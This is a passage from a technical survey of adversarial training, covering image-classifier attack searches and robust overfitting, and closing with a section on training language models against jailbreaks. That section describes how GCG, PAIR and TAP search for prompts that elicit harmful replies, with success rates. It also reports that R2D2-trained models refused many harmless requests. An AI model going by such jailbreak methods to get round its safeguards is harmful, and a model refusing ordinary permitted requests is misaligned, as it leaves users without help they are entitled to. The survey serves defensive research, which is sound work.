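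Over a whole run, this does less harm than the single step suggests. After the bad update to (0.9, −0.2), a search from a uniformly random start reaches δ = −1 with probability 0.6. If it does, the next update leads to (0.8, 0), where the worst-case loss is 1.8, the same as after two steps with the averaged gradient. Theory supports this kind of recovery when the loss is convex in the weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states Danskin's theorem for that case, in which the gradient at any maximiser is a subgradient of φ. Methods that follow subgradients can increase φ on individual steps and still converge if the step size shrinks suitably. The loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights, so for deep networks this argument is only an analogy.

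### Combining the gradients

The remedy of Latorre and colleagues, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), is to find several perturbations and combine their gradients. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which adapts the method to text classifiers, sets out the calculation. Run the search M times, compute the batch's weight gradient for each set of perturbations, and call these gradients g₁ to g_M. Then find

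> v = α₁g₁ + … + α_M g_M, with every α at least 0 and all of them adding up to 1

choosing the α's that make v as short as possible. Divide v by its length and move the weights along −v.

The shortest such v satisfies v · gₘ ≥ ‖v‖² for every m, so a small step along −v lowers all M losses. In the example above, v is the plain average, (1, 0). In Cevher's example, the gradients 1 and −1 combine to zero, and the weights correctly stay put. The guarantee covers only the perturbations found, so the loss at a maximum that all M searches miss can still rise. With seven PGD steps, each batch takes about 8 × M passes through the network instead of 8.

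Latorre and colleagues measured a narrow gain on CIFAR-10. Robustness rose faster early in training, and training was more stable, for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation. Ordinary PGD training still did better for networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, which most image networks use, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why. The corollary is flawed, but there is little sign that the flaw limits the robustness of the networks people train in practice.

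### Should the attack and the training use different losses?

In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue that the standard objective is itself a mistake. It has the attack maximise the same cross-entropy loss that training minimises, but they argue that cross-entropy is a good stand-in for the error count only in training, not in the attack.

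When a model is wrong, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least log 2, or about 0.69. The error rate therefore cannot exceed the average cross-entropy divided by 0.69. If the average is 0.2, for example, the error rate is at most 29%. Training can therefore limit errors by lowering the average cross-entropy, but an attacker who raises it isn't guaranteed to cause more errors. In the first section's example, the change with the higher cross-entropy was the harmless one.

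A logit margin has no such defect: if any allowed change causes an error, the change with the highest margin does. Robey and colleagues therefore let the attack maximise the margin and the training minimise cross-entropy. Their algorithm, BETA (best targeted attack), works like this:

```
for each image x with label y:
    for each class j other than y:
        delta_j  = K steps of PGD on logit_j - logit_y
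        margin_j = logit_j - logit_y at x + delta_j
    delta = the delta_j with the highest margin_j

loss    = mean of cross_entropy(model(x + delta), y)
weights = optimiser_step(weights, gradient of loss)
```

This training method uses the same search that MultiTargeted uses for evaluation. With ten classes and ten steps, it takes 91 gradient computations, including the one for the weight update. Ordinary ten-step training takes 11, so this is about eight times as many.

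Robey and colleagues report that BETA achieves robustness comparable to standard methods without robust overfitting, the decline in robust accuracy late in training. Cevher shows learning curves for ten-step training with both methods, and BETA's robust accuracy does not drop at the end.

Those curves may overstate robustness, because they measure robust accuracy with 20 PGD steps. Gowal and colleagues trained a network on the margin, and its weakness showed only under stronger attacks. Their result may not carry over to BETA, which searches for each rival class separately, whereas their search followed whichever rival was strongest at each step. But if BETA-trained networks have a similar weakness, a 20-step attack would miss it.

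The argument also has a gap. If the search for the highest cross-entropy were exact, the standard objective would still bound the error, because any image whose worst-case loss is below 0.69 has no adversarial example. The mismatch matters for images that training never gets below that level. CIFAR-10 has many of these, since adversarially trained networks still fail on about half of its images under attack.

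*Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, by Mianjy and Arora, also uses different losses for training and for the attack, but derives them differently. For two classes, let z be the correct class's logit minus the other's, so that the usual training loss is log(1 + e^(−z)). The attack maximises a reflected version, −log(1 + e^z), which lies below the error count instead of above it. With only two classes, both functions rank perturbations identically, but their slopes differ. When the model is confidently right, the slope of the usual loss is almost zero, while the slope of the reflected one is close to −1, which gives the search a usable gradient. This allowed Mianjy and Arora to prove, for two-layer networks, that the inner search converges and, if a straight boundary can separate the classes, to bound the number of training steps.

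### How close the search came to a maximum

A loss value alone does not show whether the search has finished. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a measure that does. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to δ at the point where the search stopped. For an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, their first-order stationarity measure is

> c = max over δ′ ∈ S of (δ′ − δ) · g = ε‖g‖₁ − δ · g

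The quantity c is the most that the loss could still rise within the ball if the straight-line estimate held. In the linear model from the section on projected gradient ascent, ε was 0.1 and the attacker wanted to lower the score 3x₁ − x₂ − 0.8, so g = (−3, 1). The value of c is 0.4 at the clean image, 0.24 after one step of 0.04, 0.08 after two steps, and 0 after the third, which is clipped. Each value is exactly how much the score could still fall.

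A value of zero means that the search can't make further progress by following the gradient. The search may not have found the worst case, because the value is also zero at a low peak or on a flat stretch of the loss. For the saturated model with a logit gap of 120, c is zero at the clean image although an adversarial example exists. The measure also grows with the loss, so it isn't reliable for comparing networks whose logits have different scales.

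Wang and colleagues stopped the search on an image once c fell below a threshold, which they lowered towards zero as training proceeded. They found that very accurate inner solutions early in training can hurt the final robustness, but that accurate solutions are necessary later. Friendly adversarial training and Amata also begin with weak searches, and Amata lost no robustness as a result.

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) suggests why a better solution would hurt. It studied a closely related effect by varying ε and tracking the first 2,000 weight updates of CIFAR-10 networks. With small ε, the weights moved quickly away from their starting values and the training error fell. With ε = 8/255, the gradients were small and the network stayed near its starting point for much longer.

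Their simplest illustration has one weight and one input, x = 1, with loss log(1 + e^(θx)), so training wants θ as negative as possible. Let the attacker move x by up to ε. At θ = 0, the worst-case loss has a kink, with slope (1 − ε)/2 on the left and (1 + ε)/2 on the right:

| ε | Slope just left of 0 | Slope just right of 0 | Effect of lowering θ below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Loss falls |
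| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Loss falls, but slowly |
| 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 | Loss rises |

At ε = 1.2, the attacker can flip the sign of x, and the best weight is 0, which makes the model give every input the same answer. Liu and colleagues prove that this happens to every linear classifier with three or more classes once ε is large enough. At ε = 0.6, a nonzero weight is still best, but when the weight is near zero, the loss slopes towards it less than half as steeply as on clean data. Deep networks also start with small weights, so the example suggests why a strong attack can stall their training at first.

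Liu and colleagues vary the size of the ball, whereas Wang and colleagues vary the quality of the search. But a search that stops early causes less damage than a full one, much as a smaller ball would, and both results favor starting training with weaker attacks. Liu and colleagues propose a schedule that starts with a small ε, increases it, and then varies it in cycles. They report higher robust accuracy than with a fixed ε and less sensitivity to the learning rate, with no extra computation.

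### What a stronger search in training buys

Mądry and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks, one ten times wider than the other, in three ways, and attacked them all with the same 20 PGD steps:

| Training | Small, clean | Small, under attack | Wide, clean | Wide, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7% | 0.8% | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 87.4% | 0.0% | 90.3% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 79.4% | 43.7% | 87.3% | 45.8% |

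Increasing the inner search from one step to seven turned networks with no robustness into considerably robust ones. No further increase in steps helps nearly as much, and Gowal and colleagues found no significant gain beyond ten. The gap between the loss a ten-step search finds and the true maximum is evidently small enough, or similar enough from batch to batch, that narrowing it further hardly changes what the network learns.

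Direct comparisons of one start with several during training are harder to find. BETA comes closest, because its nine searches per image resemble nine restarts, each with a different objective. It uses about eight times the computation but reaches only comparable robustness. DDi also needs several perturbations per image and does worse than plain PGD on standard networks. A larger network would probably use the same budget better, although in the table widening mostly helped clean accuracy (by eight points) and added only two points under attack.

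If the network is too small, a stronger search makes training worse. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. The small networks learned the digits well in ordinary training, but when trained against PGD they learned nothing and gave the same answer for every image. Liu and colleagues describe one way this can happen. A ReLU that never activates passes on no perturbation, so adversarial training favours inactive units. If all units in one layer become inactive for every training image, no gradient reaches the layers before it and the output no longer depends on the input.

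### Robust overfitting

Robust overfitting is a failure of the third part of the sum at the start of this section. *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) documented it on several datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations. Typically, robust test accuracy rises at first, jumps when the learning rate first drops, and soon afterwards begins to fall. It keeps falling for the rest of the run while robust training accuracy continues to climb. Clean test accuracy usually does not fall with it, so someone who watches only clean accuracy will not notice.

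Unlike catastrophic overfitting, the decline takes many epochs, occurs with multi-step PGD and leaves the network with much of its robustness. The inner search is not at fault in the same way, because the attack still works on the training images and the network has learned to withstand it there. With a large enough model, the training error under attack falls almost to zero, as Liu and colleagues note from earlier work. A perfect search would make that training figure more accurate, but the figure still wouldn't measure how the network performs on images it has not seen.

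The simplest remedy is to stop early and keep the checkpoint that did best under PGD on held-out images. Rice and colleagues found that plain PGD training with early stopping matched the gains of nearly all the more elaborate methods published up to then. Much of the apparent progress had come from comparing new methods with a baseline that had trained for too long. Similarly, a change to the inner loop that only slows the decline in held-out robustness will look like a better search if models are compared at the end of the run.

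Averaging the weights over the course of training also improves accuracy under AutoAttack, by about six points in the FastAT Benchmark. Measurements by Liu and colleagues suggest why. In ordinary training the gradients are nearly zero by the end, but in adversarial training they stay large, especially for larger ε, because the worst perturbation keeps jumping as the weights change. The weights are therefore still fluctuating when training stops, and averaging smooths this out.

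More data narrows the gap directly. Training on extra unlabelled images raised the accuracy of Gowal and colleagues' margin-trained network by more than six percentage points under their strongest attacks. Increasing the number of steps beyond ten never raised it by nearly as much.

The cause of the decline is less settled. One explanation is sharp minima, which are weight settings where a small change to the weights raises the loss a lot. Liu and colleagues found that training with a larger ε leads to sharper minima, and networks at sharp minima often do worse on new data. But the link between sharpness and performance on new data is disputed, because rescaling a ReLU network's weights can make a minimum sharper without changing any of the network's outputs.

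Robey and colleagues offer a second candidate, the attack's use of cross-entropy. If BETA's flat learning curve held up under AutoAttack, it would show that the choice of inner problem matters for overfitting, even if solving the usual inner problem more accurately does not. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) make the related argument that the drop in the learning rate lets the network memorise features that do not carry over to new images, and that the attack is then too weak to stop it. They propose restraining the network or strengthening the attack at that point. If they are right, a stronger attack would help late in training, which fits the finding of Wang, Ma and colleagues that accuracy in the inner loop matters most towards the end.

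## Rotations, sparse changes and mixed perturbation sets

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls. PGD suits them because the projection is simple and different starting points usually lead to similar losses. Other perturbation sets can lack either property, and PGD can then do worse than picking perturbations at random.

### Rotations and translations

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let the attacker rotate an image by up to 30° and shift it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attacker therefore chooses only three numbers: a horizontal shift, a vertical shift and an angle. Interpolation between pixels makes the loss differentiable in all three, so the attacker can use gradient ascent.

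They compared three searches:

- Gradient search starts from random parameters and takes 200 steps, each 1% of a parameter's range.
- Worst-of-10 draws ten random transformations and keeps the one on which the model does worst.
- Grid search tries every combination of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, 775 in all.

These are the accuracies they measured. "Augmented" means that training included random rotations and shifts:

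| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, augmented | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.31% | 92.62% | 90.02% | 75.96% |
| Gradient, 200 steps | 79.84% | 62.69% | 85.92% | 63.12% |
| Worst-of-10 | 73.32% | 20.13% | 79.92% | 47.83% |
| Grid | 26.02% | 2.80% | 58.92% | 31.42% |

Ten random guesses, which need only ten forward passes, beat 200 gradient steps in every column. On an augmented ImageNet network, gradient search left accuracy at 66.05%, about the same as on unmodified images (65.96%), while grid search reduced it to 32.90%.

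The steps were long enough, since 200 steps of 1% can cross the whole range twice, but the shape of the loss hinders gradient search. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for a few images and found many low peaks, and on MNIST large flat regions as well. The angles that fool an ImageNet network are scattered, with harmless angles in between. A search over thousands of pixel values can leave a low peak in many directions, but a search over three numbers has very few. Gradient search also started from only one point, while worst-of-10 sampled ten. Restarts would narrow the gap, but the full grid takes only about twice as many passes through the network as one gradient run.

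*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) also found that grid search beat gradient search. A finer grid of 7,500 transformations lowered accuracy only slightly more, so the measured accuracy is probably close to the true worst case for this perturbation set.

Robustness to pixel changes does not protect against rotations. An MNIST network trained on ℓ∞ perturbations had 1.20% accuracy under the grid, compared with 26.02% for an ordinary network.

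A grid of 775 transformations takes too long for training, so Engstrom and colleagues used worst-of-10 as the inner loop:

```
for each image x in the batch:
    repeat 10 times:
        t    = random shift and angle within the limits
        loss = cross_entropy(model(transform(x, t)), y)
        keep t if its loss is the highest so far
update the weights on transform(x, t) for the kept t
```

This takes about six times as long as ordinary training. It helped much more than training on one random transformation per image:

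| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.62% | 2.80% | 75.96% | 31.42% |
| One random transformation | 90.02% | 58.90% | 65.96% | 32.90% |
| Worst-of-10 | 91.34% | 69.17% | 76.14% | 52.76% |

*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* reports that drawing more than ten transformations per image improved these results only minimally, although Engstrom and colleagues had expected a more reliable search to improve them further.

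### Sparse changes and the ℓ1 ball

The ℓ1 ball limits the sum |δ₁| + … + |δₙ|, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot. A common limit on CIFAR-10 is ε = 12, which is enough to move 12 of an image's 3,072 values from 0 to 1.

PGD's steepest step works very poorly under an ℓ1 limit because it changes only one coordinate. If the step's ℓ1 norm can be at most α, the estimated rise in the loss is largest when the whole step goes to the coordinate with the largest gradient. For a gradient of (3, −1, 2), the estimated rise is then 3α, and moving any part of the step to another coordinate lowers it. Ten steps therefore change at most ten coordinates. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) introduces an attack called SLIDE, which divides each step equally among the coordinates with the largest gradients, for instance the top 1%.

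The projection also causes a problem when attacks clip the pixels to their valid range afterwards, as earlier attacks did. Croce and Hein (2021) showed in *Mind the Box* that this order keeps the search away from parts of the perturbation set. Suppose ε is 0.4, an image has two pixels with values (0.9, 0.5), and a step has produced the change (0.5, 0.4). Projecting onto the ℓ1 ball subtracts 0.25 from both entries so that they add up to 0.4, which leaves (0.25, 0.15). The first pixel can rise only to 1, so clipping reduces the change to (0.1, 0.15), which uses only 0.25 of the allowed 0.4.

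The exact projection handles both limits together:

```
room  = 1 - x where v > 0, and x where v < 0     (v is the change)
lam   = smallest number >= 0 for which
        sum(clip(|v| - lam, 0, room)) <= eps
delta = sign(v) * clip(|v| - lam, 0, room)
```

In the example, lam is 0.1 and the result is (0.1, 0.3), which uses the full allowance. Finding lam takes little more than sorting the coordinates. The mistake matters less for ℓ∞ perturbations, because clipping them to the ball and then to the valid range is exact.

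The valid range also changes the steepest step, because when the value with the largest gradient reaches its limit, the rest of the allowance goes to the value with the next largest. For a random image and ε = 12, the steepest step changes about 25 values. Croce and Hein's attack, ℓ1-APGD, begins by changing a fifth of all values and makes its steps sparser as it goes. In their tests, it did better with 25 steps than the older PGD attacks with 100.

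They ran it with two different losses, added two other attacks to form an ℓ1 version of AutoAttack, and tested published CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images. Two of the networks come from *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, one from Xu and Yang, and one from Kim and colleagues, which Croce and Hein had to retrain:

| Network | Published ℓ1 accuracy | SLIDE, 10 restarts | ℓ1 AutoAttack |
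|---|---|---|---|
| Three norms, average | 54.0% | 52.3% | 46.8% |
| Three norms, MSD | 53.0% | 51.7% | 46.5% |
| Kim and colleagues | 81.18% | 19.9% | 15.1% |
| Xu and Yang | 59.63% | 13.9% | 7.6% |

For the last two networks, the older SLIDE attack already removes most of the claimed robustness, so the error came mainly from weak original evaluations rather than the faulty projection. For the first two, SLIDE alone produces little of the drop in accuracy, but combining it with four other existing attacks lowers accuracy to 47.3% and 46.8%, almost as far as ℓ1 AutoAttack does.

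Training on ℓ1 perturbations can collapse even with a multi-step search. Croce and Hein trained a network with ten SLIDE steps, each changing 1% of the values. After about 4,000 batches, its accuracy fell to nearly 0% under ℓ1-APGD, although it still withstood SLIDE. They suspect that SLIDE's perturbations all had a similar sparsity, so the network learned to resist only those. Changing 5% of the values prevented the collapse but gave about 50% robust accuracy, compared with about 60% from training with ten steps of ℓ1-APGD. Tramèr and Boneh had earlier encountered the same problem and randomly chose the share of values to change in each attack.

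### Changing a fixed number of pixels

An ℓ0 limit caps the number of pixels that can change but lets each of them take any valid value. The set of allowed perturbations is not convex. If the limit is 20 pixels and two perturbations each change 20 with none in common, their midpoint changes 40. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so there are about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 of them.

Projection keeps the largest changes and sets the rest to zero, which traps the search on the pixels it has already changed. Suppose the attacker may change one pixel and the current perturbation is (0.5, 0). Even if changing the second pixel would do far more damage, a step of 0.1 per pixel gives at best (0.6, 0.1) or (0.4, 0.1), and projection resets the second pixel's change to zero.

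Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, avoid the trap by separating where the change goes from how large it is. Their attack gives every pixel a score and changes only the pixels with the highest scores:

```
p, s = random values          (p: size of change, s: score per pixel)
repeat K times:
    m = 1 for the k pixels with the highest s, 0 for the others
    g = gradient of loss with respect to delta, at delta = p * m
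    s = s + beta * normalise(g * p * sigmoid_slope(s))
    p = clip(x + p + alpha * sign(g * m), 0, 1) - x
    if m has stayed the same for 3 steps:  s = random values
```

A pixel's score can build up over several steps before the pixel enters the selection. The last line restarts only the positions and keeps the sizes found so far. A second version updates p using the gradient for all pixels, weighted by their scores. Zhong and Liu run both versions because one explores more and the other refines better.

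Shortening this search to one step greatly reduces robustness. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, trained CIFAR-10 networks and tested them against a strong combination of sparse attacks limited to 20 pixels. Robust accuracy fell from 36.2% with 20-step training to 0.0% with one-step training. With a TRADES-style loss, it fell from 61.7% to 31.0%.

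The collapse differs from the ℓ∞ kind. There, a collapsed network often fails on a shorter version of the training perturbation. Zhong and colleagues scaled the one-step sparse perturbation down and found no such weak spot:

| Share of the one-step perturbation | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.5% | 69.1% | 80.4% | 90.4% |

The strong attacks still reduced this network's accuracy to 0.0%, with perturbations far from the one-step ones. Zhong and colleagues conclude that one-step search picks the wrong pixels, so adjusting the step size does not solve the problem. Random starts and GradAlign did not solve it either. They propose combining a TRADES-style loss with soft labels, which spread some probability over the other classes, and report that this prevents the collapse and narrows the gap to multi-step training.

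### Training on several sets at once

An attacker may be free to choose among several perturbation sets. The highest loss over their union is the highest of the separate maxima:

> max over S₁ ∪ S₂ of L = the larger of (max over S₁ of L) and (max over S₂ of L)

A program can therefore search each set separately and keep the worst result, as it does with restarts. Each search covers perturbations that the others cannot reach, and union accuracy counts an image only if the model classifies it correctly after every search. During training, however, if the search in one set fails, searches in the other sets may not make up for it as further restarts could.

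Tramèr and Boneh compared this "max" strategy with an "average" strategy, which trains on the perturbations from every set. They used ℓ∞ with ε = 4/255 and ℓ1 with ε = 2000/255, or about 7.8, on CIFAR-10:

| Trained on | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, average | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
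| Both, max | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Max has the better objective if the attacker can choose the set, but its lead of 1.7 points is small for a test on 1,000 images. With ℓ∞ perturbations and rotations, the lead is half a point. Both strategies clearly beat training on one set, though neither matches the specialised networks on the sets those networks were trained on.

Some conflict between robustness to different perturbation types is unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh construct a task with one strong feature and many weak ones, where a small ℓ∞ change reverses all the weak features and an ℓ1 change reverses the strong one. If an input's strong feature points to class A and its weak features point to class B, it may be an A after the ℓ∞ attack or a B after the ℓ1 attack. A classifier cannot distinguish these cases, so its accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 100%, however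 good the inner search is.

The computation grows with the number of perturbation sets. Tramèr and Boneh used 10 steps for ℓ∞ and 20 for ℓ1, for a total of 31 passes per batch including the weight update. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) instead draws one norm at random for each batch, so it runs only one search but trains on each set less often. MSD tries a step for every norm at each iteration and keeps the one that gives the highest loss. Accuracy against the union of the sets remains low on harder data. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which routes each image among several expert networks, reports 18.23% on CIFAR-100 for the union of the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls, compared with 15.21% for MSD.

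An attacker who can combine perturbations is stronger still. Tramèr and Boneh split the allowance between a rotation and an ℓ∞ change. The max-trained network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 65.7% under the union to 56.0% under this combined attack, and on MNIST it fell from 83.8% to 62.6%.

### Masking in networks trained on several norms

On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh found gradient masking in networks trained with multi-step searches on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls. They attacked each network with PGD, using 100 steps from each of 40 starts, and with the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's answers. These are the ℓ2 results:

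| Trained on | PGD | Boundary Attack | All ℓ2 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 only | 74.7% | 81.7% | 71.8% |
| ℓ∞ only | 78.1% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| All three, average | 77.7% | 64.6% | 58.3% |
| All three, max | 75.7% | 59.7% | 56.0% |

An attack without gradients should normally be weaker than PGD, as it is in the first row. In the other rows it is stronger, so PGD is following misleading gradients.

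The cause is the threshold filters described in the section on random starts, which ignore pixel values below about 0.3. An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.3 cannot raise a black pixel above the threshold, so the filters give real protection against it. An ℓ2 or ℓ1 attack can raise a few pixels well above it, but the filters' gradient is zero at a black pixel, so it does not show which pixels to change.

The ℓ∞-trained network is more accurate under ℓ2 PGD than the network trained against ℓ2 PGD. Masking would therefore have lowered the ℓ2-trained network's training loss further, but training happened not to produce it. Adding ℓ∞ perturbations favors learning the thresholds, which also weaken the ℓ1 and ℓ2 searches. The max strategy cannot correct this because it only chooses among the perturbations its searches find.

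### Choosing a search

Whether a grid is practical depends on the number of free parameters. With five values per parameter, a grid has 125 points for three parameters, 15,625 for six and about 9.8 million for ten. For up to three or four parameters, a grid is the best choice for evaluation, and worst-of-k is a good choice for training.

With more parameters, gradient search is usually better than random search, but only a comparison at equal compute can confirm this. A gradient step takes a forward and a backward pass, so 100 steps should be compared with at least 200 random trials. When there are thousands of parameters, independent random draws are too weak a baseline because their effects cancel out. It is better to compare against a random search that changes part of the image at a time and keeps every change that raises the loss, such as the Square Attack in AutoAttack. Some distance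 measures also have no practical formula for the projection. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* handles these with a general solver for constrained problems, which only requires the distance to be differentiable almost everywhere.

If random search finds errors that gradient search misses, an evaluation should count the errors from both, and training should use whichever finds the higher loss for the same computation. In Croce and Hein's ℓ1 tests, 100 steps of gradient search with ℓ1-APGD lowered accuracy further than 5,000 queries of random search with the Square Attack on 11 of 12 networks. The Square Attack also took about 25 times as many passes. On the remaining network, whose layers pass on only their largest values (see the section on gradient masking), accuracy was 41.4% under gradient search and 20.2% under random search.

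## Adversarial training of language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes a reply by repeatedly predicting the next token. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for jailbreaks, which are wordings that get an answer anyway. Adversarial training still uses two loops. The inner loop searches for a jailbreak while the model's weights are fixed, and the outer loop trains the model to refuse it.

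The perturbation set is harder to define for language models than for images. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) point out in *HarmBench* that an image attack must leave the picture looking the same, while an attacker can send a language model any text. The attacker also wants a particular kind of reply, not just any error, so the inner loop usually raises the probability of a chosen harmful reply.

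### Searching over words

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of a few thousand numbers. Software can compute the gradient with respect to an embedding, but a small step along it ends at a point between tokens that no text produces. An attacker who has to send text can only swap one token for another. Each swap changes the embedding by a large amount, and the gradient gives a poor estimate of the effect of large changes.

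Suppose that an embedding is a single number e, that the current token lies at 0, and that the search wants to raise the score e − e²/2. The slope at 0 is 1, so the estimated gain from a jump equals its length:

| Candidate token's embedding | Estimated gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.63 |

The gradient ranks the worst candidate first, so searches over tokens use it only to draw up a shortlist. They then run the model on every shortlisted candidate, keep the best one and discard the rest in a single round, whereas successive halving eliminates candidates over several rounds.

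Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the standard attack of this kind, tries 512 candidates per step. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, count 513 forward passes and one backward pass per step, compared with one of each for a PGD step on an image. According to Mazeika and colleagues, a full search for one prompt takes 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre processor, for a model with only 7 billion parameters. A short training run of 500 updates with eight prompts each would need 4,000 searches, or about 56 days on one A100.

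### A pool of prompts

Mazeika and colleagues avoid fresh searches by keeping old prompts, an idea they take from free adversarial training. Their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), works on a fixed pool:

```
pool = 180 pairs of (prompt, harmful reply)

repeat 500 times:
    batch  = 8 random pairs from pool
    improve each prompt in batch by 5 steps of token search
    put the improved prompts back into pool
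    away   = -log(1 - P(harmful reply | prompt))
    toward = -log P(refusal | prompt)
    usual  = ordinary training loss on harmless conversations
    update the weights to lower away + toward + usual
    after every 50 updates:  reset 20% of pool
```

A prompt gets about 11 search steps on average between resets, while the model's weights keep changing. The resets serve as restarts because they eventually replace a prompt that has settled at a poor local maximum with a new one. The whole run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 processor-hours, about a tenth of the estimate for fresh searches.

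The HarmBench benchmark contains 400 harmful text requests. The table gives the share on which each attack succeeded, mostly according to a classifier that agreed with people on 93% of test replies. Zephyr 7B shares its base model with R2D2 but had no training to avoid harmful output, while Llama 2 7B Chat had conventional safety training:

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
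| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

In PAIR and TAP, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the target's replies, without using gradients. R2D2 gave little protection against these attacks. On the 200 requests that need no accompanying text, GCG never succeeded against R2D2, while TAP succeeded 76.5% of the time. In an image classifier, such a result would suggest gradient masking, but here the two attacks also search different texts, because GCG only changes a string that it adds to the request. Training against such strings gave much less protection against requests in fluent prose. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that training may have to include several different attacks.

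The comparison with Zephyr also mixes two effects, because R2D2 trained the model to refuse harmful requests as well as to withstand a search for adversarial prompts. Even without an attack, harmful requests succeeded about two thirds of the time on Zephyr and 14.2% of the time on R2D2.

Some of R2D2's robustness came from refusing too much. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the style of HarmBench's, and the model answered only 42.5% of them. It refused "Tell me a story", probably because its training prompts were mostly commands. When they repeated the PAIR attack on 40 harmful requests, the attack succeeded on 60% of them according to their table (40% according to their text), compared with the published 48%.

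### Gradient ascent on embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues drop the requirement that the perturbed input be text. Their attack moves the embedding of each token in the request within an ℓ2 ball, so ordinary gradient ascent works again:

```
for each harmful request x, with refusal y and harmful reply h:
    e = embeddings of the tokens in x
    repeat 10 times:
        g     = gradient of log P(h | e + delta) with respect to delta
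        delta = delta + alpha * sign(g)
        shrink each token's part of delta to length eps if it is longer
    update the weights to raise P(y | e + delta), lower P(h | e + delta)
    and keep the answers to harmless requests good
```

They set ε to 0.05 to 0.1 times the average embedding length, depending on the model, although their list of settings gives 0.3 for two of the models. The terms for y and h have cut-offs, because a model that pushes either too far stops answering harmless requests. They call this version CAT. A second version, CAPO, measures the probabilities relative to those of the original model and needs no harmless training data.

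One adversarial example takes 20 passes through the network, compared with 2,570 in R2D2. For the full training run, they claim at least a 299-fold saving. That figure assumes that R2D2 uses 2,000 updates with 32 prompts each, but Mazeika and colleagues report 500 updates with eight prompts each. Correcting the number of updates lowers the saving to 75-fold, and correcting the number of prompts as well lowers it to about 19-fold.

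Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models on 40 harmful requests and the 40 harmless ones:

| Model and training | Harmless requests answered | GCG succeeds | PAIR succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 97.5% | 25% | 40% |
| with CAT | 65% | 5% | 40% |
| with CAPO | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2B | 100% | 70% | 27.5% |
| with CAT | 100% | 5% | 15% |
| with CAPO | 100% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 87.5% | 90% |
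| with CAT | 100% | 17.5% | 77.5% |

This training used neither GCG nor PAIR, so robustness did transfer from embeddings to text, but unevenly. Every model improved greatly against GCG, while PAIR still broke Mistral 7B on more than three quarters of the requests. With 40 requests, each one changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points, and an observed rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

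The small set of harmless requests also misses some refusals. When the same researchers asked the models 5,700 ordinary exam questions in chat form, a Zephyr model trained with CAT refused 217 and R2D2 refused 308. The two methods were therefore much closer on this test.

Training Gemma with a similar preference loss but no attack lowered GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points, so the perturbations matter. Training with a one-step attack lowered it by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 points for ten steps, but reduced general ability slightly more. Nothing like catastrophic overfitting appeared, but the test covered only one small model and one attack, and in image classifiers the collapse often came only after many epochs.

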